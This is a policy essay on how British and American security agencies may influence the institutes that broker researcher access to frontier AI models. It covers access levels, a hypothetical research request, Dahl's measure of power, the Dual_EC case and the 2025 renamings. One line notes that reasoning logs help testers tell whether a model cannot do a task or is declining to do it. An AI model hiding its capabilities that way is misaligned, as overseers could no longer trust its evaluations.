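# National security agencies and the institutions that broker researcher access to frontier AI models

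## How researchers reach frontier models, and where security agencies come in

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and they mostly keep their best models on their own servers and sell access to them. Outsiders need the company's cooperation to study such a model, whether to measure how much it helps a hacker or to find out when it deceives its users. Britain and the United States each now have a government institute that acts as an access intermediary between developers and some researchers. An access intermediary obtains models from developers, often before release, and either uses that access for research and testing or passes it on. Security bodies are government organisations whose main task is defence, intelligence, nuclear weapons, cyber defence or the policing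 of national threats. They are interested in the same models and work with both institutes.

Government access to models can grow while outside researchers' access does not. Since 2023 the British and American governments have secured early access for their own testers. It is much less clear that academics and non-profit groups have gained anything comparable.

### Consent and the grades of access

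A trained model's weights are a very large file of numbers, and whoever holds them can run, inspect and retrain the model. Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can study these open-weight models without special permission, but they lag behind frontier models. The AI Security Institute, Britain's intermediary, found that two leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Researchers who want to know what the newest systems can do therefore have to work with closed models. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outsiders' access to those remains at the developer's discretion and often stops at the ordinary API, the channel through which a program sends text to a model and receives its answers. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to give external evaluators "appropriate"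 access but, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, leaves open what that means in practice.

The lowest level of access is the public interface, where a researcher can question the released product and read its replies. This is useful for studying what customers encounter. It is a poor way to find out what the underlying model can do, because refusals and filters hide some of its capabilities, and query limits can leave too few results for sound statistics.

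Safeguards-off access removes part of the obstacle. The developer supplies a "helpful-only" version of the model, which does not refuse requests, or switches off the separate programs that screen requests and answers. The tester still sees only outputs, but they are closer to the most that a determined misuser could get from the model. However, a dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only version in a real cyberattack.

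Internal access goes further. In its weaker form, the tester sees some of the model's inner workings, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word. In its full form, the tester can examine everything, including the weights, and retrain the model. Developers also hold training data, internal test results, and logs of the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Reasoning logs help a tester tell whether a model cannot do a task or is declining to do it, and developers sometimes share them with testers who otherwise see only outputs. Developers rarely share other internal access or material, and they have a commercial reason to hold it back, since even word probabilities can let an outsider work out a model's size and design.

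Pre-deployment access refers to timing and can come at any depth. It is valuable because findings can still change the decision to release the model. Evaluators often get little time. AISI and Apollo Research, a non-profit evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, whereas the longest external evaluations last more than 20 working days. Charnock and colleagues therefore rate access on separate scales for depth, supporting information and time. A claim that a body "has access" to a model means little without details of all three.

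### What each party wants

The developer wants evidence that will persuade governments and customers that its model is safe, and it wants to hear about faults before the public does. It weighs these benefits against leaks, embarrassment, staff time and delay to the release. The outside researcher wants in-depth access, enough time, later access to the same version so that others can repeat the work, and freedom to publish a result the developer dislikes. The intermediary wants to tell ministers or officials what is coming. It can offer the developer specialist knowledge of weapons, among other things, but it also depends on the developer continuing to grant it access.

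Charnock and colleagues argue that controls common in other industries, such as temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements, on-site reading rooms and personnel screening, can deal with most of the developer's worries. That seems right for trade secrets. These controls are less obviously sufficient for a model that can break into networks, since one bad tester could harm people who have no connection with the company. Security agencies have their strongest reason to intervene in those cases.

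### The British and American institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was set up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025. It grew out of a government team, the Foundation Model Taskforce, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a civilian ministry. AISI says it has £66 million a year in funding, more than 100 technical staff, and pre-deployment access to leading models. It has no legal power to demand that access. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026), the arrangement depends on the companies' goodwill, and only legislation could change that.

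The American institute is smaller and less settled. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and placed it in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. NIST now lists it as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump switched from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence" in September 2026 (CNA, *Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight*, 2026), though the abbreviation CAISI still appears on NIST's pages. The centre receives $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, and had no permanent head in November 2026, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*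 (2026).

CAISI also works through agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in 2024, and both partnerships continue on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, as NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Their agreements cover testing before and after release, and developers may hand over versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026).

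NIST describes such agreements as voluntary. In June 2026 the centre still had no statute of its own, and a House committee was advancing a bill to put it into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An executive order that month called for a further voluntary framework for government review before release, and the White House had no plans to publish its terms, Fortune (2026) reported.

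### What outsiders actually receive

AISI and CAISI mostly test models themselves and broker little access for anyone else, so calling them intermediaries can mislead. AISI tells prospective recruits that its staff get priority access to top models, but it does not promise this to the researchers it funds. Working at AISI is therefore probably the surest way to reach an unreleased model through it.

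The largest of its grant programmes, the Alignment Project, pays for research on making AI systems behave as their makers intend. The first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries and funded 60 projects from a £27 million fund, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of that money, and Anthropic and Microsoft are also in the coalition of funders, so companies whose models need outside scrutiny are paying for some of the outside research. According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, grantees get up to £1 million, cloud computing, credits for using models through an API, and an AISI researcher to consult. The listed support does not include pre-deployment, safeguards-off or internal access.

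AISI's smaller schemes are similar. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, its Challenge Fund offers up to £200,000 and the chance to work with AISI experts, with extra money or computing power in some cases. Collaborators may well see more in practice than these terms promise. AISI also gives away its testing software, Inspect, which other governments' institutes and independent evaluators use. Inspect helps outsiders run better tests on models they can already reach.

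Grantees face light conditions by the standards of security work. For the Alignment Project, the AI Security Institute (AISI) checks an applicant's legal registration, finances and risk of fraud but sets no nationality bar, according to *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). Publication has become slightly more restricted. Under the AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), recipients had to make every reasonable effort to share their results with the public and to release software as open source. For the Alignment Project, AISI decides any limits on publication case by case. It cites the source of the funding and commercial sensitivity as reasons, so the change is not evidence that a security agency was involved.

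In the United States, the clearest recent example of an outside partner is Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems. It has had a joint research agreement with the centre since February 2025, and in October 2026 it released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models on it. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale asked the government which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry. The work mainly benefited the state, which gained a test that developers had not seen. FedScoop does not mention Scale receiving privileged access to models in return.

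Outsiders with deeper access have tended to get it directly from the developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives as examples the pilots that METR (another non-profit evaluator) and Apollo Research ran with companies, and the testing by AISI and CAISI. Everyone else depends on what the institutes publish, and it is uncertain how much they will continue to release. The Associated Press reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, though NIST is still seeking public comment on the centre's draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps a user with a task.

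### The security bodies

In Britain, GCHQ is the intelligence agency that intercepts and deciphers communications. Its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helps government, companies and the public defend their networks. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) does research for the Ministry of Defence, including on protection against chemical and biological weapons.

In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Department of Defense, does similar work to GCHQ and protects the government's most sensitive systems. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, maintains the country's nuclear weapons and oversees the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories, which design and engineer those weapons.

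Security agencies hold knowledge that developers and universities lack. Someone testing what a model knows about a weapon has to know whether its answer is correct, and the correct answer may be secret. NIST directs CAISI to coordinate with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and with the intelligence agencies.

### One request followed through the chain

Suppose a university group in Leeds wants to test whether an unreleased American model, with its refusals removed, could help a novice break into a water plant's controls. One of the group's four members is a doctoral student from abroad. The case is artificial, because none of the grant programmes above offers this kind of access, but a security body could change the outcome at each of the following steps.

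1. The group writes to the developer. The likeliest answer is no, for ordinary commercial reasons. The choice may also not be wholly the developer's. In June 2026 two White House offices asked OpenAI to confine its GPT-5.6 model at first to partners the government had approved, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). One of them, the Office of the National Cyber Director, has cyber defence as its main business. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relayed a CNBC report that Anthropic's and OpenAI's lists of partners for their cyber models would now need government approval. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases and that companies take part voluntarily. But the same government had just blocked two Anthropic models for weeks, and a company that remembers this has good reason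 to treat a request as an instruction.

2. The group turns to AISI, which can help only if it has the model. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, according to press reports that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite. Access returned after 17 days. A project that needed a new model in those weeks would have had to wait along with AISI.

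3. AISI considers whether the question deserves its time. Attacks on water plants are the NCSC's concern too, and its opinion would carry weight. It could move the project up the list, or tell AISI that it would sooner do the work itself.

4. AISI looks at the people. Its usual grant checks would let all four through. For a safeguards-off model with hacking skills, a security body could press for security clearance, an official finding after a background investigation that a person may be trusted with classified information. American export law might separately rule out the student from abroad.

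5. The test begins. A realistic one needs details of actual weaknesses in control systems, and some of those may be classified, which means that only cleared people with a need to know may see them. CAISI's own remit is to lead unclassified evaluations. The sensitive part could therefore pass to the NSA or a national laboratory, or in Britain to GCHQ or Dstl. The group might end up supplying the questions and never seeing the answers.

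6. The group writes its paper. The NCSC might ask for a delay until manufacturers have repaired the flaws, which is normal practice in computer security and often sensible. Officials might also ask the group to leave out its method, or classify the findings altogether.

The four researchers would at least be able to see the later interventions. At the first two steps, they would probably either be refused by the developer or be told by AISI that it had no model to share, and they might never learn that a security body was involved.

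## What counts as influence by a security agency

Suppose AISI refuses the Leeds group access. A security agency may have asked it to, the developer may have wanted to protect trade secrets, or AISI may have had nobody free to supervise the work. The refusal letter could be the same in all three cases. Whether the agency influenced the decision depends on what AISI would have decided without the agency's involvement.

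A security body influences an access intermediary to the extent that it changes what the intermediary would otherwise decide about what to study, who may study it and what to publish. This test comes from *The Concept of Power* by the political scientist Robert Dahl. Dahl imagines standing on a street corner and commanding drivers to keep to the right. They do, but they would have anyway, so nobody would say he controls the traffic. A policeman who makes cars turn at a junction where most would have gone straight does control it.

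Dahl measures power as the difference between two probabilities:

M = P(x if A acts) − P(x if A does not act)

Here A is the security body and x is a decision by the intermediary. In an invented example, AISI on its own would hold back 2 in 10 of its reports on hacking for more than three months, but holds back 7 in 10 when the NCSC objects. The NCSC's influence over delay is then 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5.

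Such a figure covers only one kind of decision. Dahl saw no satisfactory way to combine power over different matters into a single score. Saying that GCHQ influences AISI therefore means little without specifying which decisions it influences. An agency could control what happens to every cyber report and have no say in research on persuasion.

### Six channels

A security body can alter an intermediary's decisions by at least six routes, and each leaves some trace that an outsider can look for.

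| Channel | What the security body does | What an outsider might see |
|---|---|---|
| Legal home | Owns the intermediary or gives orders to its head | The statute or announcement that names the parent body; who appoints the director |
| Money | Pays for some of the work and can stop paying | Budget lines, grant terms, funders named in papers |
| Staff and secondments | Supplies people who keep their ties to it | Official biographies; where senior staff came from and where they go next |
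| Tasking | Asks for particular tests or hands over questions | Joint reports; new projects that follow soon after a request |
| Control of entry | Decides which people or institutions may reach a model | Clearance or nationality conditions in job adverts and grant calls |
| Control of information | Decides what the intermediary may learn or publish | Gaps in reports, long delays, findings that officials cite and nobody else can read |

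Legal home is the easiest of these both to check and to overinterpret. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, published in July 2026, AISI is to move to the Cabinet Office from the science department, which the government is breaking up. The Cabinet Office does some security work. In April Starmer (2026), then prime minister, told Parliament that it had permanently taken over the Integrated Security Fund, which pays for work against threats to the country. The government's vetting service is also to join a new agency within the Cabinet Office. But the Cabinet Office's main job is to serve the prime minister and cabinet, so the move does not put AISI inside a security agency.

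Funding is the channel of influence that historians know best, chiefly from the military funding of physics after 1945. It may give the funder less control than it expects. Braun (1993), in *Who Governs Intermediary Agencies?*, studied the agencies that stand between governments and scientists in the United States, Britain, France and Germany, and found that they grew close to the researchers they paid. This made scientists more willing to accept government programmes, but it also made the programmes negotiable. A security agency that funds research through an intermediary could likewise find its priorities weakened.

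Contact between the two sides is much easier to prove than tasking. Narayan (2026), then the minister responsible for AISI, said in *Artificial Intelligence* that the institute works with the national security community. In a House of Lords exchange printed in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, another minister said that AISI had worked with the NCSC on advice to companies about the risks from Anthropic's Mythos model. Dahl treats such a connection as necessary for power, since nobody can influence a person they cannot reach. Contact is not sufficient, however, because AISI might have given companies the same advice on its own.

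### Advice, priority and veto

Influence also varies in strength. A security body may only advise, leaving the intermediary free to reject its view. It may have priority, so that its requests are handled before other work. Or it may have a veto, which lets it stop a project, exclude a person or block a publication. Priority is easy to overlook because no request is refused, but a university group that waits six months for a model may find that a newer one has replaced it.

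A security agency's formally advisory role can carry much more influence in practice. American law obliges NIST, CAISI's parent agency, to consult the NSA on cryptographic standards. In the mid-2000s NIST was preparing a standard for pseudorandom generators, the programs that supply the unpredictable numbers used to make secret keys. The NSA contributed a generator called Dual_EC and two fixed values for it to use. In 2005 researchers noticed that whoever chose those values could have chosen them in a way that made the output predictable to them. In 2006 others showed that the output failed statistical tests for randomness. NIST kept Dual_EC in the standard, with the NSA's values as the default.

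*NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, gives the reasons. The Defense Department was already using Dual_EC, and NIST thought a deliberate weakness unlikely. NIST also had no specialist on its staff in elliptic curves, the mathematics behind Dual_EC. It advised against using Dual_EC only in 2013, after documents leaked by Edward Snowden described an NSA programme for putting weaknesses into commercial encryption. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist on the review panel, thought it highly likely that the NSA had built in a trapdoor, and concluded that NIST had deferred to the NSA when it should have used its own judgment.

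This is one of the few cases where the records show fairly well what would have happened without the agency's involvement. NIST's own contributions to the standard used a different kind of mathematics, and by Felten's account NIST kept Dual_EC at the NSA's request. Without the NSA, the algorithm would very probably not have been in the standard. The committee's remedy was that NIST "must be in a position to assess" the NSA's advice "and reject it when warranted". Whether the recipient can do this is a good working test of whether advice is only advice. For example, an institute with no weapons chemists of its own can hardly reject a weapons laboratory's advice on chemistry.

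A 1989 agreement between NIST and the NSA came closer to a formal veto. Under it, a joint group reviewed new security techniques before NIST disclosed them. If the agencies still disagreed after 60 days, either could take the dispute to the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce, and NIST could take no further action until it was resolved. Felten thought an effective veto for the NSA would have been inappropriate and possibly contrary to statute. The corresponding paragraph of the 2010 agreement keeps the review but omits the ban on NIST acting during a dispute.

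The definition of influence covers changes that improve a decision as well as changes that make it worse. The NSA's influence on NIST had both effects. Its suggestions strengthened one part of the Data Encryption Standard, an older government cipher, but it also argued for the shorter key that made the cipher obsolete sooner.

### Other explanations

A security agency has influenced a restriction if the restriction goes beyond what the intermediary and the developer would have wanted anyway. Even without GCHQ, developers would insist on locked rooms and confidentiality agreements, and researchers would withhold details of a dangerous flaw until it was fixed, so many restrictions can look like an agency's work when they are not. An agency might turn a two-month delay for repairs into an open-ended one, or add a nationality requirement to a rule about locked rooms.

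Elected ministers can redirect an institute too, and they answer to Parliament for it. Kyle (2025), then science secretary, wrote to the chair of a Commons committee on 24 February that AISI's new name better reflected its focus on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud. An agency may have suggested the change to him. In an example from Dahl, a company president's new policies all turn out to have come from the head of sales. Only a dated record of who proposed what would reveal this kind of influence. Without that record, it is fairer to treat a minister's decision as the minister's own.

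The companies whose models AISI tests could also influence it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as the repeated diversion of regulation from the public interest towards the interests of the regulated industry, by that industry's own intent and action. AISI is not a regulator, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe its dependence on developers' goodwill, which exposes it to the same pressure. The *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* called for safety evaluation to be insulated from industry partnerships. Personal ties can also give companies influence. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee saw a clear conflict of interest when the chair of ARIA, a public research funder, intended to keep that post while taking a lobbying role with Anthropic.

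If AISI never publishes an unflattering report, either a company or a security agency could be responsible. An outsider can't tell which without finding out who asked AISI not to publish.

Carpenter and Moss accept that interests other than industry can capture a regulator, so on their account a security agency might capture an institute. Anyone alleging this would have to show that the public lost by it, which is hard when national security is itself a public interest. Influence is easier to show because it requires neither intent nor harm. Their distinction between weak and strong capture also applies to influence. Capture is weak when the public is better off with the regulator than without it, and strong when the public would be better off abolishing or replacing it. By the same reasoning, an institute may still be worth having even if an agency can veto its cyber findings.

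### Three imagined institutions

A civilian institute in a science ministry might have 80 testers, 40 of them on loan from an intelligence agency. Before the loans, four of its ten projects concerned weapons or hacking, and now eight do. Nobody ordered the change, but the loaned staff proposed the work they knew how to do, and the agency will decide their next promotion. If the institute would otherwise have hired civilians with wider interests, the agency has changed four projects in ten, which is a lot. If instead those posts had been empty for a year, and the ten old projects continue alongside eight new ones, the agency has still changed the agenda but has displaced no existing projects, and a university researcher has much less to complain about.

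An institute inside an intelligence agency that publishes everything it finds, including embarrassing results, is a clear case of security housing. But the agency has no influence over publication if a civilian institute would have published the same results. Any influence it has is over the choice of subjects. For example, the institute could publish every result but never examine how intelligence services use AI. One could test for this influence by comparing the proposals the institute rejected with those rejected by a similar civilian institute. If the two lists matched, and outsiders could get access on the same terms, the housing would have made no difference to research.

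Even a charity with private money, independent trustees and a free choice of topics can depend on a security agency. For example, six of its twenty researchers might need clearance to enter the rooms where the models are, with a single agency sponsoring all six, meaning that it vouches for their need to be there. The agency could quickly end their work by withdrawing its sponsorship. Dahl distinguishes the base of someone's power, which lies idle until they exploit it, from the means by which they exploit it. The agency has a base here even if it never withdraws sponsorship or threatens to. Once the charity starts leaving out findings to protect its access, the agency has influence, even if it has never refused anything. Finding a second sponsor would probably make the charity more independent than any change to its constitution would.

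So an agency can own an institute and barely affect its research. An agency may also be able to shut down a charity's most important work without having any formal tie to the charity. Housing an institute within a security agency makes several of the channels of influence easier to use, but does not show that the agency uses them.

### Evidence when the alternative is invisible

Nobody can observe AISI deciding the same case both with and without GCHQ's involvement. Dahl ends his essay with a dialogue about this difficulty, in which a sceptic suggests giving up the general concept of power because the data to measure it rarely exist. A theorist replies that the definition still provides a standard for judging the rough measures people use and for seeing where they go wrong. At least three rough measures are available for access intermediaries.

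The most accessible evidence is an institute's research agenda before and after it gets a new director, funder or parent department. Researchers can compare the share of projects on security topics in the year before the change and the year after. But if models become much better at hacking in the same year, any sensible institute will do more cyber work anyway. Comparing the institute with a similar one that had no such change helps separate the effect of the new director, funder or department from the effect of outside events.

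Refusal rates can show whether applications of similar quality fail more often for some topics or nationalities than for others. The overall rate is weak evidence of a security agency's influence. AISI's Alignment Project rejected more than nine in ten applications, but a limited budget could explain that. Refusal rates also leave out people who were deterred from applying by a clearance requirement in the advert, so the mix of applicants should be monitored too.

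The useful measure of publication delay is the time from the end of testing to release, compared between security topics and others. Release dates alone can mislead. The letter that the AI Security Institute (2026) addressed to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November came out the next day, but the prime minister's office chose to publish it, so its timing does not show how quickly test results are released. Slow responses can also be ambiguous. In September the Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that AISI had taken almost two months to confirm a request for a meeting, but AISI was changing both its director and its department that summer, which explains the delay at least as well as secrecy does.

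All three measures share a flaw that Dahl calls the problem of the chameleon. A senator who guesses how the majority will vance and votes the same way looks powerful in the voting record. An agency that requests a test AISI had already planned would likewise appear influential. Dated minutes and emails are the best way to correct this error, but outsiders seldom see them.

These methods can be applied to AISI's recent leadership. Adam Beaumont, previously GCHQ's chief AI officer, became interim director in autumn 2025. The appointment appeared to cement a focus on national security, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, and Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, read it as a step away from safety. Both are reasonable guesses based on Beaumont's career. Before anyone alleges capture, Carpenter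 and Moss want evidence of an actual shift in policy and of action by the interested party that could have caused an appreciable part of it. A claim of influence needs similar evidence, with AISI's earlier practice as the baseline. In October 2026 AISI was still featuring a study of how AI models persuade people, published in *Science*, alongside its cyber work. That fits poorly with a wholesale turn to intelligence priorities, though the study may have begun before Beaumont arrived. Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026, as UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported, and Henry de Zoete, a government adviser and technology founder, took over. If the share of security projects rose under Beaumont and falls under de Zoete, the case for GCHQ's influence will be much stronger than one based on Beaumont's career alone.

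## The British and American renamings of 2025

Neither AISI nor CAISI had a statute when it took its new name in 2025. Each institute's mandate, the set of tasks its government had given it, was in policy papers and announcements that the government could replace with a press release. A renaming changes the mandate when those tasks change too. In 2024, an academic who wanted AISI to test models for racial bias could cite a passage in its founding paper that covered the request. By March 2025, AISI could reply that ministers had given the subject to someone else.

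### What British ministers announced

Peter Kyle, then UK science secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, his department said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

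The renaming came with a new criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, on subjects including the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also partner with Dstl, the defence ministry's science laboratory, to assess the risks of frontier models. In the same release, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change".

On 24 February Kyle wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee and made a written statement to Parliament, both of which were more informative than the press release. In the letter, Kyle (2025) said that work on bias would go to the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a scheme that supports remedies for discrimination by AI systems, and to his department's work on AI assurance. He had also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed. He warned that some risks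 might come from the models themselves, with no malicious user involved. The press release had left out these risks, so anyone who read only the release could reasonably have thought that the institute would stop working on them.

The government described the change in bias work in two incompatible ways. The release and the letter said the institute "will not focus" on bias, which sounds like a decision about the future. In the statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said that the team's work did not centre on free speech or on deciding what counts as bias, and that the new name reflected priorities the team had always had, implying that it had no such focus to give up.

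### Continuity, narrowing or a turn to defence

Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, took the second view, saying in the press release that its focus had been on security from the start. Bhatti, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, agreed that the focus was not new, but complained in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* that the government was reinforcing an already narrow focus. She would have preferred an institute that helped people use AI.

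Mark Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes Michael Birtwistle, associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI. Birtwistle called the change a "significant narrowing of focus" and feared that the renamed institute might now deal only with a far smaller set of risks. His main complaint was that the government had explicitly excluded bias from the institute's scope, leaving it unclear who would deal with harms that ministers had earlier promised it would tackle. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the move a downgrade of ethical considerations.

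Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, worried instead that superficial testing in the name of security would clear frontier AI systems for use in defence and national security before they were ready. Khlaaf (2025) read the Dstl partnership as a sign that the government was turning to such uses.

Britain and the United States both refused to sign an international statement on AI at a summit in Paris, days before Britain renamed its institute. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) treats the refusal and the renaming as parts of one British shift towards American priorities. That may be right about the policy, but Britain can't have been copying the American institute's new name, because it renamed its own institute almost four months earlier.

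### The British documents of 2023 and 2025 compared

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the original institute on 26 October 2023. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), he promised that it would explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. A week later, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out four areas for early evaluations: misuse of a model's capabilities, impacts on society, the safety and security of the systems themselves, and loss of human control. The table compares the risks in that paper with those in the three British documents of February 2025.

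| Risk | Founding paper, November 2023 | Documents of February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes |
| Cyber-attacks | Yes | Yes |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | No, though Sunak's speech covered both | Yes, with a new team |
| Persuasion and disinformation | Yes | No mention |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | Outside the institute's focus |
| Freedom of speech | No mention | Outside the institute's focus |
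| Privacy and psychological harm | Yes | No mention |
| Effects on democracy | Yes | Only a general aim of protecting democratic values |
| Weak safeguards and insecure model weights | Yes | No mention |
| Loss of human control | Yes | Absent on 14 February, present on 24 February |

Hogarth's claim, though limited, is well supported. In September 2023, two months before it became the institute, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced a seven-member advisory board in its first progress report. Three members, including the director of GCHQ, held national security posts. Sunak argued in his speech that only governments could properly assess risks to national security, and the founding paper gave the same reason for creating a state institute. The UK government's introduction to its 2023 AI Safety Summit also put misuse and loss of control first and left wider social risks mainly to other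 international bodies.

From the start, however, the mandate went beyond security. Bias was Sunak's first example of a risk the institute would study. The founding paper proposed evaluations of biased outputs and systemic discrimination, and suggested tools for finding bias in training data. The taskforce had arranged for the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to help it develop social evaluations. In a later progress report, the AI Safety Institute announced that Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, would lead its work on societal impacts. At the time, the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* also listed societal impacts as one of the institute's four kinds of risk.

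On paper, Birtwistle was right that the government removed bias. His fear that the institute would work exclusively on national security went beyond the evidence, as Kyle's letter showed ten days later. Excluding free speech did not change the institute's remit, because the founding paper had never included it. Ministers may have wanted to reassure people in London or Washington who suspected a "safety" institute of policing opinions, but none of the three documents gives that as a reason.

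The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development got the direction of the change wrong. Its database entry, *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)*, attributes the new name to a broader mandate covering both safety and security, but the founding paper had already put both in scope.

In 2023 it had also used "AI security" in a much narrower sense, to mean protecting AI systems from attack, theft and leaks, while "AI safety" meant preventing almost any harm from AI, deliberate or accidental. By those definitions, a model that helps someone make a nerve agent is a safety problem, but in 2025 ministers called it a security problem. So the institute had already been doing most of the work that the new name describes. Accidental and social harms are the subjects that fit badly under it.

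The case for a turn to defence is weaker. The founding paper had already said that the institute would draw on specialists from the defence and national security community. In his letter, Kyle gave Dstl the job of helping to assess models' "dual-use scientific capabilities", meaning knowledge that serves both peaceful and harmful ends, and he described this collaboration in the present tense. Testing models for danger is not evidence that the institute would help the armed forces adopt AI, although Dstl could use what it learned from the tests elsewhere. Khlaaf knew the institute's origins better than most critics did, because in 2023 the taskforce had named her as the leader of its joint work with Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity company.

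None of these critics dwelt on academic access, the difference that matters most for outside researchers. In 2023 the government said that companies too often kept advanced AI out of the reach of academics and civil society, and that the institute would work to involve both groups. Sunak promised to make its work available to the world. The documents of February 2025 do not mention academic access, and Kyle promised in his statement to share the research with Britain's allies. A two-page letter has less room than a founding paper, so the omission does not prove that the government had dropped the aim, and AISI's later grants to outside researchers suggest that it had not. Still, ministers did not renew the 2023 promise, which researchers could have quoted back to them.

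### The American change of June 2025

The American institute began with aims close to Britain's. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary, spoke of safety standards, testing of advanced models and collaboration on research. Her department's November 2023 announcement also asked the institute to develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content and to provide testing environments where researchers could evaluate emerging risks and address known impacts.

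Raimondo's successor, Howard Lutnick, announced the new centre on 3 June 2025. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he said people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and that such standards would no longer limit innovators. He also said the centre would keep commercial systems secure to national security standards. Carvao (2025), writing the next day, found this language somewhat contradictory. The announcement changed little in law, because the institute had never had the power to stop a company from doing anything.

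The department gave CAISI six tasks:

1. Write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry to develop voluntary standards.
2. Make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber, biological and chemical ones.
3. Assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems, and the state of international competition.
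4. Look for security flaws and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden ways of making a system misbehave.
5. Coordinate with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies.
6. Represent American interests abroad against burdensome foreign regulation, and work for American dominance of international standards.

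The first two tasks continue the old institute's main work. NIST remained the parent body, and agreements with companies remained voluntary. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie, speaking for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the continuation of a core mission under a new name. The fifth task also continued earlier work, since the institute had led a taskforce with several of the same departments from November 2024.

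The third, fourth and sixth tasks changed the centre's job more, requiring it to compare national industries, inspect foreign products and argue the American case abroad. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the centre would focus more on the potential of commercial systems while continuing to test for safety and vulnerabilities. Lutnick's statement uses the word "safety" only in the old institute's name.

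The list no longer includes either of the specific jobs from 2023. Dropping the testing environments matters more for researcher access, because that job was the closest the American government had come to telling its institute to give researchers somewhere to work. CAISI became industry's main point of contact in government instead. It can still make agreements with evaluators, and NIST has announced a research agreement between the centre and OpenMined, a non-profit. But none of the six tasks requires it to accommodate a university group.

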